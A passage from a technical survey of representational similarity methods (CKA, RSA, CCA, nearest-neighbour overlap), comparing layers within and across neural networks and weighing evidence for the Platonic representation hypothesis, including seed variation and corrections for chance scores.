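A difference between the within-model matrices of A and B shows only that the models don't match perfectly layer by layer. If every layer of A had a CKA of 1 with the layer at the same depth in B, the two matrices would be identical. The inference requires that both matrices use the same index, inputs and recording points, and that sampling error doesn't explain the difference.

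The triangle inequality also gives a limit for imperfect matches. Let θ be the angle between two layers, as before, and let k and l be two depths. Going from layer k of B to layer l of B by way of A shows that

|θ(Aₖ, Aₗ) − θ(Bₖ, Bₗ)| ≤ θ(Aₖ, Bₖ) + θ(Aₗ, Bₗ)

Suppose layers 3 and 9 have a CKA of 0.95 in model A and 0.30 in model B. The corresponding angles are 18.2° and 72.5°, a difference of 54.3°. At least one of the two layers must then be 27.2° or more from its counterpart in the other model, so its CKA with that counterpart is at most 0.89. Corresponding layers can therefore be quite similar across the two models even when the within-model matrices differ this much.

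The largest possible difference between two models' matrices is for a pair of layers to have a CKA of 1 with each other in one model and 0 in the other. This shows only that at least one of the two layers has a CKA of 0.71 or less with its counterpart in the other model. For example, two successive layers of model A could both represent an object's type and colour, with equal variance, while model B represents only the type in the first layer and only the colour in the second. The CKA between the two layers is then 1 in A and 0 in B, but each layer of A has a CKA of 0.71 with the corresponding layer of B.

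Two models can also have different within-model matrices when their layers match at different depths. Suppose a four-layer model A goes through the representations P, Q, R, R, while B goes through P, P, Q, R. The first two layers are identical in B but not in A, so the within-model matrices differ. Yet both models contain the same three representations, and the cross-model matrix would show, for example, that layer 2 of A matches layer 3 of B.

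## Within-model and cross-model comparisons of the same networks

A few studies have computed both within-model and cross-model similarity matrices for the same networks, or compared separate training runs directly. When a small image classifier is trained from several seeds, the runs have similar within-model heatmaps, and their layers are also similar across runs. In larger classifiers, the within-model heatmaps still look alike, but many of the layers differ between runs.

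### Agreement in a small network, disagreement in large ones

The most direct comparison is in the 2020 study by Nguyen and colleagues. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ten seeds for each combination of width and depth. For several runs of one design, they arranged the CKA heatmaps in a grid like the table of six layers in the first section, with each run's within-model matrix on the diagonal and the cross-model matrices elsewhere.

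For ResNet-38 at its standard width, all the heatmaps looked much the same. The network is too small to have a block of similar layers, and its within-model heatmaps had the usual fine grid pattern from the residual connections. The cross-model heatmaps had the same pattern, so here the runs did represent the photographs in similar ways.

By contrast, every run of the wide and deep networks had a block, although its size and position varied from seed to seed. In the cross-model matrices, layers outside the blocks were somewhat similar, but layers inside them were highly dissimilar, even though the blocks were the brightest regions of the within-model heatmaps.

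Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison between wide and deep networks with similar test accuracy. In networks without blocks, layers at the same relative depth were similar, so a layer halfway through the wide network resembled one about halfway through the deep network. When a network had a block, the layers in the block didn't resemble those of the other network.

Networks with the same accuracy can also make different errors. On CIFAR-10, two hundred networks of a deep design averaged 94.09% accuracy and two hundred of a wide design averaged 94.08%, but the two groups tended to misclassify different images. They differed much more than two groups of the same design did. This comparison uses only the networks' predictions, so it doesn't depend on the properties of CKA.

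### Blue backgrounds in one run, white in another

Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that the few images that cause a block differ between runs, which explains how every run can have a block without the runs sharing one. In one run of a 164-layer network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones. Tests with plain blue and plain white images confirmed the difference (see the section on blocks).

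When one component holds nearly all the variance in each of two layers, linear CKA is close to the squared correlation between those components. Suppose the component in each run separates 1% of the images from the rest, with no images in common between the two runs. The correlation is then −0.01/0.99, or about −0.01, so the cross-model score is about 0.0001. Within either run, the same images stand out in every layer of the block, so the score there is close to 1.

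But two runs can have a score near zero even when they represent most images the same way. Suppose two identical layers each have 100 uncorrelated units of variance 1, measured on 1,000 inputs. If we add 100 to the first unit for ten inputs in one layer and for ten other inputs in the second, that unit has a variance of 100 in each layer but no longer correlates between them. The other 99 units still match perfectly, but CKA is 99/(100² + 99), or about 0.01. The table compares this with the constructed example from the section on blocks, in which two unrelated layers had the same ten unusual inputs.

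| The two layers | Unusual inputs | CKA, all inputs | CKA without the unusual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | The same ten in both | 0.97 | 0 |
| Otherwise identical | Ten in one, ten others in the second | 0.01 | 1 |

A researcher who wants to know how similar two runs are on ordinary images should remove both runs' dominant images before computing the cross-model matrix. Nguyen and colleagues report removing such images only for within-model heatmaps, so the low scores between blocks don't show how similar the runs are on ordinary images.

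Their experiments with training give indirect evidence. Three changes weakened or eliminated the blocks:

- Pretraining, in which a network first learns from another dataset, made blocks fainter, though the largest networks still had them.
- Shake-Shake regularization, which adds parallel branches to the network and combines them at random during training, eliminated the blocks at every size tested.
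- The penalty on a dominant first component, described in the section on blocks, also eliminated them.

In all three cases, corresponding layers of different runs became more similar. Perhaps the dominant images had obscured agreement on the other images. But each change also affects what the networks learn, so it may have created some of the agreement. If the pretrained runs all began from the same weights, part of their similarity would come from that.

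In one 110-layer network, the first component began to account for most of the variance after about 30 training steps. Nguyen and colleagues found that blocks already differed between seeds near the start of training. They attribute the differences to both the starting weights and the batches of images each network receives.

### Finding the corresponding layer in another run

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for similarity indexes that uses two networks of the same design, trained from different seeds. For each layer of the first network, the test finds the layer of the second with the highest similarity score. If the index is good, this should be the layer at the same position. They ran the test on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over all pairs of networks.

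They also ran it on the ten translation transformers from the section on CCA, whose encoders have 12 attention and MLP steps each. In 2025, *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* repeated the test on five training runs of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, two early language models. The table gives the share of layers that each index matched correctly. The translation transformer and GPT-2 figures are for the running sum in the residual stream.

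| Index | Image networks | Translation transformers | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% | 69% | 61% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 99.1% | 98.1% | not tested | not tested |
| SVCCA | 15.1% | 84.7% | 50% | 44% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 95.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% | 16% | 7% |

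The SVCCA figure for the image networks is from its best variant, which averages squared correlations. These networks have nine layers, excluding the final output, so guessing would find the right layer 11% of the time. PWCCA and CCA did no better than chance. The plain mean of the CCA correlations found the right layer only 1.4% of the time, so it systematically favored wrong layers.

Differences in width are a likely cause. If every channel at every position counts as a unit, the first layer of these networks has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 units, while the last layers have far fewer. On the 50,000 training images, an unrelated layer would have a mean squared CCA of about 0.33 with that first layer (using the formula in the section on computing the matrix). A narrow late layer could therefore score higher with the other network's wide early layers than with its matching late layer.

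In the transformers, every layer has the same width and this advantage disappears. All the indexes passed at each of the four places in a step where Kornblith and colleagues recorded activations, and mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of them. The gap between 99.3% and 15.1% therefore applies to one kind of image network and doesn't show that CKA is always the better index for comparing runs.

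Linear CKA did worst on the running sum in the residual stream. In the transformers, it matched 73.6% of the layers there, against 95.6% when activations were recorded after the learned scaling of each unit. Neighbouring states in a residual stream are nearly alike, so the correct layer is hard to tell from those beside it. The test counts a miss by one layer the same as a miss by ten, so the index may still usually find about the right depth in GPT-2 small, despite its score of 69%.

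*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* reported better results with its own index, which matched 88% of layers in GPT-2 small and 89% in GPT-2 medium. For each layer, the method selects a dictionary of tokens whose activations can be combined to approximate those of other tokens. The score for two layers is the number of tokens in both dictionaries divided by the number in either. Each dictionary entry is a specific token in a specific text, so it refers to the same thing in every model.

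The matching test uses only the order of the scores in a cross-model matrix, so an index can pass at any level of similarity. If a layer scores 0.31 with its counterpart and 0.30 with every other layer, the index passes. The test also assumes that layers at the same position should match best. Two runs could reach the same representation at different depths, and an index that detected this would score lower on the test.

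Kornblith and colleagues compared groups of ten networks to judge the level of similarity. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, had similar early layers, and both were much less similar to untrained networks. The similarity in early layers therefore came from training and not only from the shared design and inputs. Later layers were less similar across the two datasets.

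### How much of the geometry two runs share

Neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain need to know whether one training run is representative of all runs of the same design. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) tested this with RSA in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*. They trained ten nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10, giving each the same images in the same order, so that the networks differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%.

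For each layer, they computed an RDM from 1,000 test images using correlation distance. They then squared the Pearson correlation between the RDMs of the same layer in two networks to get the share of variance in distances that the two networks had in common. Averaged over the 45 pairs of networks, this share was high in the first layer and fell to 44% in the last, equivalent to an RSA correlation of about 0.67. The lowest share was 71% in a second, seven-layer design and 62% in AlexNet, a larger network that they trained on many more photographs.

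Using different starting weights lowered the agreement about as much as training on separate images of the same classes. So a researcher who compares two designs using one run of each could mistake ordinary variation from the starting weights for an effect of the design.

Mehrer and colleagues also compared all 90 layers of the ten nine-layer networks with one another, within and across networks. Later layers resembled other layers of their own network more than they resembled the corresponding layer in another network.

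Even when layer matching is near-perfect, a layer can be more similar to a neighboring layer in its own network than to its counterpart in another network. Suppose layer 8 of network A has a similarity of 0.9 with A's layer 7, 0.5 with layer 8 of network B, and 0.4 with B's layer 7. The matching test compares A's layer 8 only with B's layers, so it correctly matches it to B's layer 8 but can't detect the higher similarity within A.

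Distances between classes were much more consistent across runs than distances between individual photographs. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each of the ten classes and compared the distances between those averages, the shared variance in the last layer was 88%, compared with 44% for individual images. Averages over random groups of images were less consistent, so averaging alone doesn't explain the higher figure. Consistency for images of the same class dropped much as it did for all images. Training pushes a network to separate classes, such as cats and trucks, but hardly constrains the distances between images within a class.

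The 44% figure also depends on the distance measure. With Euclidean distance, the same layers shared 74% of the variance. Subtracting the mean activation pattern before computing correlation distances raised the agreement slightly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the shared variance to 65% at the best setting. Mehrer and colleagues attribute part of this gain to tighter clusters around the class averages, which were already arranged similarly across runs.

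Agreement between runs in the last layer was highest after the first pass through the training data and fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between agreement and accuracy. The paper recommends analysing groups of networks, as one would analyse groups of people in an experiment.

### Networks that generalize and networks that memorize

Agreement between runs also depends on what the networks have to learn. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with the same set of shuffled labels. Shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can only memorize the training set. Both groups fitted their training labels almost perfectly.

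The early layers, measured with PWCCA, were as similar among the memorizing networks as among the networks with correct labels, probably because simple features such as edges are useful whatever the labels are. In later layers, the networks with correct labels were clearly more alike than the memorizing ones, though they still differed considerably. Two memorizing networks were no more similar to each other than either was to a network with correct labels, even though they had memorized the same list of labels.

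The similarity of the networks' outputs depended on the probe set. On training photographs, the outputs within each group were nearly identical because the networks had fitted the same labels. On new photographs, only the networks trained on correct labels gave similar outputs. Two networks can therefore have very similar outputs on training data because they learned the same answers, yet respond differently to other inputs.

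Morcos and colleagues also varied the width of the networks from a quarter to seven times the standard. Wider networks were more accurate and more alike across seeds, and the correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance was −0.96. They compared a random sample of 128 channels at every width, so the higher CCA scores that wider layers get by chance can't explain the result.

This seems to conflict with the dissimilar blocks in wide residual networks. The choice of index can't fully explain the conflict, because Kornblith and colleagues used linear CKA and also found that wider networks were more alike. Their networks had ten layers and no residual connections, while the wide networks with blocks had at least 14 layers. Perhaps the shallower networks had no dominant images, but neither study of width checked for them.

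The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, also matters. Morcos and colleagues compared 200 networks of one design, trained on the same dataset. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates, even though all had similar training loss and many had similar test accuracy.

### What carries over to current models

These older results come mostly from classifiers trained on hundreds of passes through the same small set of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusions mainly to large networks with relatively little training data, and note that language models, which are trained on much larger and more varied datasets, need separate study. The exact percentages should not be applied to current models, but newer experiments support some of the patterns.

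Training runs of the same network differ more in their deeper layers. *TextTeacher* (2026) compared three small vision transformers trained from different seeds and found similar early layers but substantial variation in the deeper ones. Adding a language-based training objective made the deeper layers more alike.

A more demanding training task may leave less room for differences between seeds. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained models on one or more tasks. In layer 5, CKA was as low as 0.48 between models trained on different single tasks, but above 0.84 in every comparison between models trained on two tasks. Models trained on the same tasks from different seeds also became more alike as the number of tasks grew. This fits the finding that networks that generalize are more alike than networks that memorize, although adding tasks also changes the amount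 and variety of training data.

Recent studies can also use more seeds. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) compared the attention and MLP outputs of 30 small transformers at corresponding positions, which gives 435 pairs of networks. Each network appears in 29 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an error estimate should treat the networks as the sample. The study also cautions that a high CKA doesn't identify which features two models share.

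Among studies of language models, *Logic Before Language* gives the clearest example of using within-model and cross-model matrices together. Its four models share a 14-layer design, and all developed blocks of similar layers. However, the middle layers of the model that began with logical derivations differed from those of the text-only model. That model's blocks were also the most distinct, so the within-model matrices showed some sign of a difference, but only the cross-model matrices could measure it.

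Matching heatmaps may be less common when models differ in design. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* found that different language models had distinctive heatmaps even on the same data.

In the image networks, the dominant inputs differed from run to run and lowered the cross-model scores. They could have the opposite effect in language models, where the very large activations often belong to the first token of a text, so two models may share them. If the probe set has one row per token, this would raise the CKA between the models, as in the first row of the table of constructed layers. Researchers should therefore compute cross-model scores, too, with and without first tokens.

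## Evidence that a claim of convergence between models needs

Convergence between models is a trend in which their representations of the same inputs become more alike as the models get larger, become more capable or learn more tasks. A cross-model matrix compares two models, so it gives one point on such a trend, and testing a claim of convergence takes many points. Researchers should also make several decisions before they see any scores, because each decision can create or remove a trend.

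### What to fix before measuring

- **The inputs.** All the models process the same probe set. If they take different kinds of input, the inputs come in pairs, such as a photograph for a vision model and its caption for a language model.
- **The index** and its invariances.
- **The null baseline,** usually from shuffled inputs, because the chance score of an index such as CKA rises with width.
- **The rule for choosing layers,** for example the last layer of each model, the average over all layers, or the best-matching pair.
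- **The models.** They need to differ in whatever supposedly drives the convergence and as little as possible in everything else. Several seeds per design show how much two runs differ anyway.

Yao and colleagues point out that the choice of invariance can determine the result before anything is measured. If all invertible linear maps are allowed, any two layers that are wide enough for the probe set match, so convergence is trivial. If only rotations and shifts are allowed, the absolute distances between representations must be the same in both models, which is hardly possible when their widths and training objectives differ. Most published tests allow rotation and scaling, but only because the chosen index happens to be invariant to them.

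The choice of inputs matters just as much. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) scores each image by how much a group of vision models agree about it, and shows that selecting images by this score changes the measured similarity between vision and language models. A trend that holds on one probe set could therefore be weaker on another.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

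The main current claim of convergence is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different objectives, training data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption are both partial records of the same scene. A vision model learns from images and a language model from text, but both get better by modelling the world that produced their data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

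Their index is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input i, it takes the k closest inputs in model A, N_A(i), and the k closest in model B, N_B(i), and counts how many are in both:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

In the four-input example from the section on RSA and CKA, the activations are 0, 1, 3 and 7 in the first layer and 0, 2, 3 and 9 in the next. With k = 1, three of the four inputs have the same nearest neighbour in both layers, so the overlap is 0.75. The overlap is 0 between the first layer of model A and the first layer of its shuffled copy B, from the section on within-model matrices, so the index detects the shuffle even though it left those matrices unchanged.

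Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and grouped them by how many of a standard set of vision tasks each could solve. Models that solved many tasks were more similar to one another than models that solved few.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language models with vision models on images from Wikipedia and their captions. The overlap between a language model's nearest neighbours and those of the vision models increased roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. CLIP models, which learn from images and text together, had the highest overlap with language models, but training them further on image classification lowered it. Language models whose representations were closer to those of a strong vision model also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

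Huh and colleagues offer several explanations for convergence. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Another is that a larger model can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. They also note that models that learn from different senses may never have identical representations, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

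Huh and colleagues' evidence for convergence is a correlation across models that others had trained. Better models were also larger and had more training data, so the comparison can't show which of these produced the overlap. The original result also relied on measuring similarity by shared nearest neighbours. With CKA, Huh and colleagues reported only a very weak trend, even among models with the same kind of input.

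### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest similarity score. Gröger and colleagues show that this rule favours deep models.

Each entry of the matrix has some random variation, and a maximum picks out the entries where that variation happens to be high. If models A and B have L_A and L_B layers, the maximum is over M = L_A × L_B pairs. For unrelated models whose entries have a mean of μ and random variation of size σ, the expected maximum is at most about

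μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. The maximum of 100 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above their mean, and that of 1,000 such scores is 3.2 above it. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, which makes the real effect smaller, but it still grows with depth. Larger models are usually both deeper and wider, so their best score rises for two reasons that have nothing to do with agreement.

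The correction applies the permutation null to the maximum itself. The researcher recomputes the whole matrix after each shuffle and records its maximum, then compares the real maximum with the shuffled ones. Correcting each entry separately before taking the maximum is not enough. When Gröger and colleagues tested this on unrelated synthetic models of 2 to 128 layers, the best score still rose with depth.

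They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 1,024 captioned images, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, released in 2022 and 2023. The vision models came from five families, including CLIP and DINOv2. The widest layers had eight times as many units as there were inputs, which is far into the range where CKA scores are high by chance.

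For each index, Gröger and colleagues correlated the scores with a ranking of the language models by ability. Before the correction, the correlation for linear CKA was 0.86, a much stronger trend than Huh and colleagues had described. The correction lowered it to 0.45, and lowered the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The chance level of that index is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, whatever the width of the layers.

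The models had similar sets of neighbouring inputs, but the distances between those inputs were not similar. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends mainly on the distances between close inputs, showed no similarity after the correction. Comparisons between video and language models gave the same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap, although the overlap rose clearly only for the two largest video models.

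Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry. The Platonic claim implies the Aristotelian one, because models that agree on every distance also agree on every neighbour.

### How the correction can remove a real trend

*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes half of this result. It shows that correcting a maximum can reverse a trend even when the representations stay the same. For the LLaMA models, the correlation between CKA and model size was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it.

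This happens because chance scores differ between layers. The chance CKA score for a pair of layers is √(γ_A γ_B)/(n − 1), where γ_A and γ_B are the layers' participation ratios, the measure of effective dimension from the section on computing the matrix. The shuffled maximum tends to come from the layers with the highest γ, so the correction subtracts the chance score of those layers even when the real maximum comes from quite different ones.

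In a made-up example, the best-matching layers have a chance score of 0.10 in both a pair of small models and a pair of large models. The large models also have layers with a chance score of 0.25, which match each other poorly.

| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Chance score of the best-matching layers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest chance score of any pair of layers | 0.10 | 0.25 |
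| Best score, corrected with its own chance score | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Best score, corrected as a maximum | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The large models are more alike at their best-matching layers, but their corrected maximum is lower. Correcting the best pair with its own chance score does not solve this, because that score does not account for the pair having been selected as the best of many. Choosing the layers in advance avoids both problems. When *From Plato to Aristotle* did this, at the middle and last layers, the trend in corrected CKA with language-model size kept the same direction. Debiased CKA is another option, because its chance score is zero for every pair of layers.

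Neighbour overlap has the same chance level everywhere, so its trend remains with or without a correction for chance. There is therefore fairly solid evidence that these models converge on which items are neighbours, but whether they converge on the overall geometry is an open question.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

CKA uses all the inputs and the sizes of their similarities, whereas neighbour overlap uses only nearby inputs and ignores how near they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences.

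To compare relations across the whole probe set, they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the four-input example, both layers have the tree A–B, B–C, C–D, so the score is 1.

To bring distances in, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

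w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the scaled lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. With the correction for the best layer pair, agreement on both neighbours and tree links rose with the models' ability. As τ got smaller, the scores fell and the trends flattened for both. You et al. conclude that models converge on near and far relations, but much less on distances.

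The strict settings, however, require almost exact agreement. If a distance differs by 1% between two models, the weight is 0.99 at τ = 1, 0.37 at τ = 0.01 and practically zero at τ = 0.0001. Almost no independently trained models would match closely enough for the last setting, so a flat trend there is weak evidence about whether distances are slowly becoming more alike.

Comparing trees also tests global structure less than it appears to, because most of the evidence repeats the evidence from nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models it studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The other shared links were more common than chance would explain, but their number was not shown to rise or fall with model size.

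How close a "neighbour" is depends on the size of the probe set. Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, but among a million inputs they are the closest 0.001%. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the probe set while keeping the number of neighbours, k, fixed, and found that the overlap between vision and language models dropped, while the overlap between models with the same kind of input was far more stable. At a coarse level, vision and language models agreed almost as well as two models of the same kind, but they agreed less about the order of inputs within a class. More detailed captions improved agreement, though the gain levelled off before the longest captions.

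*Back into Plato's Cave* interprets this as a sign that the shared structure is coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the drop to the changing scale, because the overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the probe set. The two readings are compatible. A vision model and a language model might both place dogs near other dogs but differ in which two dogs they place closest together.

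Two models can learn the same things and still place the same inputs at different distances from each other. *From Plato to Aristotle* analyses two idealized models that learn from pairs of related inputs with different training objectives. With enough data, a squared distance of D in one model becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a constant. For t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.2 and 2 become 0.36 and 1.73. The order of the distances stays the same, so every input keeps the same nearest neighbours, but CKA is below 1. The proof covers only these idealized models, and several of the paper's related predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

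### Arguments for and against convergence

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) defend the Platonic hypothesis in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They propose that a model represents an object as a weighted sum of a few directions, one for each of its attributes. For example, a model might represent a dog as a weighted sum of directions for "animal", "furry" and "pet". An object's attributes are facts about the world, so all good models share them, but the directions and weights depend on the model.

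The inner product of two objects then mainly reflects how many attributes they share. Objects that share many attributes are neighbours in every good model, but their exact distances vary with the model's weights. This would explain why neighbours match better across models than distances do.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, networks that express each representation as a combination of a few active features. The sparse features of two models were often more alike than the models' original representations. Similarity between language models and text-embedding models was also higher for common words than for rare ones, as one would expect if limited training data adds noise.

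Some researchers argue that CKA doesn't rise with width merely by chance. They think wider models have room for attribute directions that overlap less, which makes the inner products more accurate. They may well be right, but a baseline is still needed. The permutation null shuffles the models' real representations, with whatever structure they have, and the chance scores still rise with effective dimension.

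Yamins and Nayebi defend convergence with theorems about networks that solve a hard task with as few units as possible. Suppose two such networks have similar architectures, and a linear map (plus a constant shift) turns one network's activations into the other's at two consecutive layers. Then the individual units that the task requires must also match, up to scaling. If the task requires at least 300 of the 500 units in a layer, at least 60% of the layer's units match in this way. A second set of theorems shows that a match at the last layer implies a match at the earlier layers.

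The theorems explain why harder tasks could produce more agreement, but their assumptions are strong. Large trained networks often have units and layers they don't need, and a vision model and a language model have different architectures and solve different tasks.

A philosophical objection concerns the word "reality". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that models may develop similar internal structures but deny that similarity scores show what those structures represent. If an internal state occurs when a model processes an image of a dog, and sometimes when it processes an image of a horse in poor light, the correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state stands for dogs or for dog-like shapes. Even a perfect similarity score between two models would leave that question open for both.

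Landau and Keren suggest studying how a state affects the model's later computation. Their objection is compatible with a modest version of the hypothesis, that models converge on similar statistical structure, which is the only version that RSA, CKA or neighbour overlap could support.

### What a high cross-model score leaves open

Two models may respond to different properties of the inputs even when a comparison meets every condition so far and the score is high. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed an example of this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

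1. They trained an image classifier on small photographs in ten classes and measured the distances between the classes in its last convolutional layer.
2. They added one coloured pixel to every photograph, at a position that depended only on the class. Classes that were far apart in the first network got pixels that were far apart in the image.
3. They trained a second network on the altered photographs. It relied entirely on the pixel, and without it performed near chance.
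4. They compared the two networks with RSA.

On photographs with the pixel, the RSA score was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's distances. It was also low for all the pixel-trained networks on photographs without the pixel.

A repeat of the experiment used recordings from the visual cortex of macaques in place of the first network. A network that used only a small patch of each image matched these recordings as well as a network trained on the unaltered images did.

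Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels deliberately, and real data may seldom contain such a perfect coincidence. But weaker versions are likely, because many properties vary together across categories. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so a network that uses shape and one that uses texture would arrange the classes similarly. The experiment also suggests fixing this by adding inputs that combine properties from different categories, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's texture.

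A second problem is that CKA gives more weight to high-variance features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the two largest principal components reflected almost only that feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

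The consequences for CKA are easy to calculate if the features are uncorrelated. The proportions here are invented.

| Network A | Network B | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 90% easy feature, 10% hard feature | 90% same easy feature, 10% a different hard feature | 0.99 |
| 90% easy feature, 10% hard feature | 50% same easy feature, 50% same hard feature | 0.78 |

The first two networks, which compute different things, score higher (0.99) than the second two, which compute the same things (0.78). The second score may be lower only because those networks learned the features in a different order. Lampinen and colleagues stress that a feature's share of the variance is a poor measure of its role in the computation.

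A third question is whether similar models will change in similar ways with further training. *The Geometry of Updates* proves that similarity of representations cannot answer it for a model's output layer. For one example, the update to that layer is the product of the activations a and the errors e, where e has one entry for each possible output. The overlap between two such updates is

(a·a′)(e·e′)

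If two tasks produce identical activations but their errors involve different outputs, the similarity between their errors is zero, so their updates don't overlap. RSA, CKA and SVCCA compare only activations, so they give this pair the same score as two identical tasks.

One experiment with language models kept the prompts fixed and changed only the word the model had to answer with. The task was to pick the training data that would help most with a new target. Choosing by activation similarity was correct 20% of the time, which is chance, while a method that also used the errors was correct 66.7% of the time. When the data came from naturally different subject areas, the two methods performed about equally well. The proof that similarity scores can fail at this task covers only the output layer and doesn't show that they always fail.

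Similarity scores between models carry some information about behaviour. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision models by their representations and by the answers that simple classifiers gave when trained on those representations. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance agreed best with the similarity of the answers. Linear regression from one model's units to the other's, a common method in neuroscience, agreed only moderately. Some of this agreement may come from the easy contrast between trained and untrained models, which CKA and Procrustes distance also separated well.

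### Several seeds, several kinds of training data

A CKA of 0.5 between two models isn't enough to show that their training data made them different, because two runs on the same data might score no higher. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) separates the effect of the data from that of the seed by using 25 language models, trained on five corpora with five seeds for each. All have the GPT-2 small architecture and the same tokenizer. Untrained models of the same design serve as a reference.

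The corpora are short English stories, Python programs, functions written in C, and the same functions as assembly code and as machine code. All the models then process the same English sentences. Parra averaged CKA over layers 4 to 11 (counting from 0).

| Training data | Average CKA between seeds |
|---|---|
| English stories | 0.90 |
| Machine code | 0.86 |
| C | 0.81 |
| Python | 0.71 |
| Assembly | 0.69 |
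| None (random weights) | 0.67 |

These scores are the ceilings for comparisons between corpora. Models trained on Python and models trained on C had a CKA of 0.50, clearly below the 0.71 and 0.81 within each group, so the training data made a difference beyond the seed. Among the code corpora, C and assembly, which contain the same functions, produced the most similar models, at 0.62. Python and machine code scored only 0.23. All three scores between corpora are lower than the 0.67 between untrained models, which shared a design and had not learned anything that would make them differ.

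The probe set has 243 sentences and the layers have 768 units. The formula in *From Plato to Aristotle* gives a chance score of about 0.26 for the untrained models in the last layer, where their participation ratio is 62, and 0.11 for the models trained on stories, where the ratio is about 26. If Parra used ordinary CKA, the real gap between trained and untrained models is larger than the gap in the table, because chance raises the untrained models' scores more.

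Agreement between seeds is not enough to support a claim of convergence, as the models trained on machine code show. Their participation ratio is two to three, so a CKA of 0.86 means the runs match along only a few directions. When Parra compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, the story models reached an RSA score of 0.14, and no code model exceeded 0.07, about the level of untrained models. But on a second set of sentences the machine-code models scored highest, so the match with the brain depends on which sentences are used.

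The design has limits. The number of training passes through each corpus varied from 0.35 for the assembly code to 6.8 for the Python files. The probe sentences are in English, but only one group of models learned mainly from English text. All the models are the same size, so the experiment can't show whether larger models converge.

A direct test of convergence would also vary model size. Researchers would train models of several sizes on each of a few corpora, with a few seeds for each combination, and compare all the models at layers chosen beforehand. If models converge across training data, the similarity scores between models trained on different corpora should rise towards the scores between models trained on the same corpus as the models grow. If both sets of scores rise together, larger models are merely more consistent from run to run. No one seems to have done such a study on large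 language models, probably because of the cost. Most evidence on the Platonic hypothesis comes from public models with one run each.

### Choosing layers with the help of within-model matrices

Within-model similarity matrices can help a researcher choose which layers to compare before reporting the maximum similarity between two models. A model with 32 layers and one with 40 have 1,280 pairs of layers. If each model's matrix shows four groups of similar layers, the researcher can take the middle layer of each group and compare 16 pairs instead. Layers from the same group would mostly have given similar scores.

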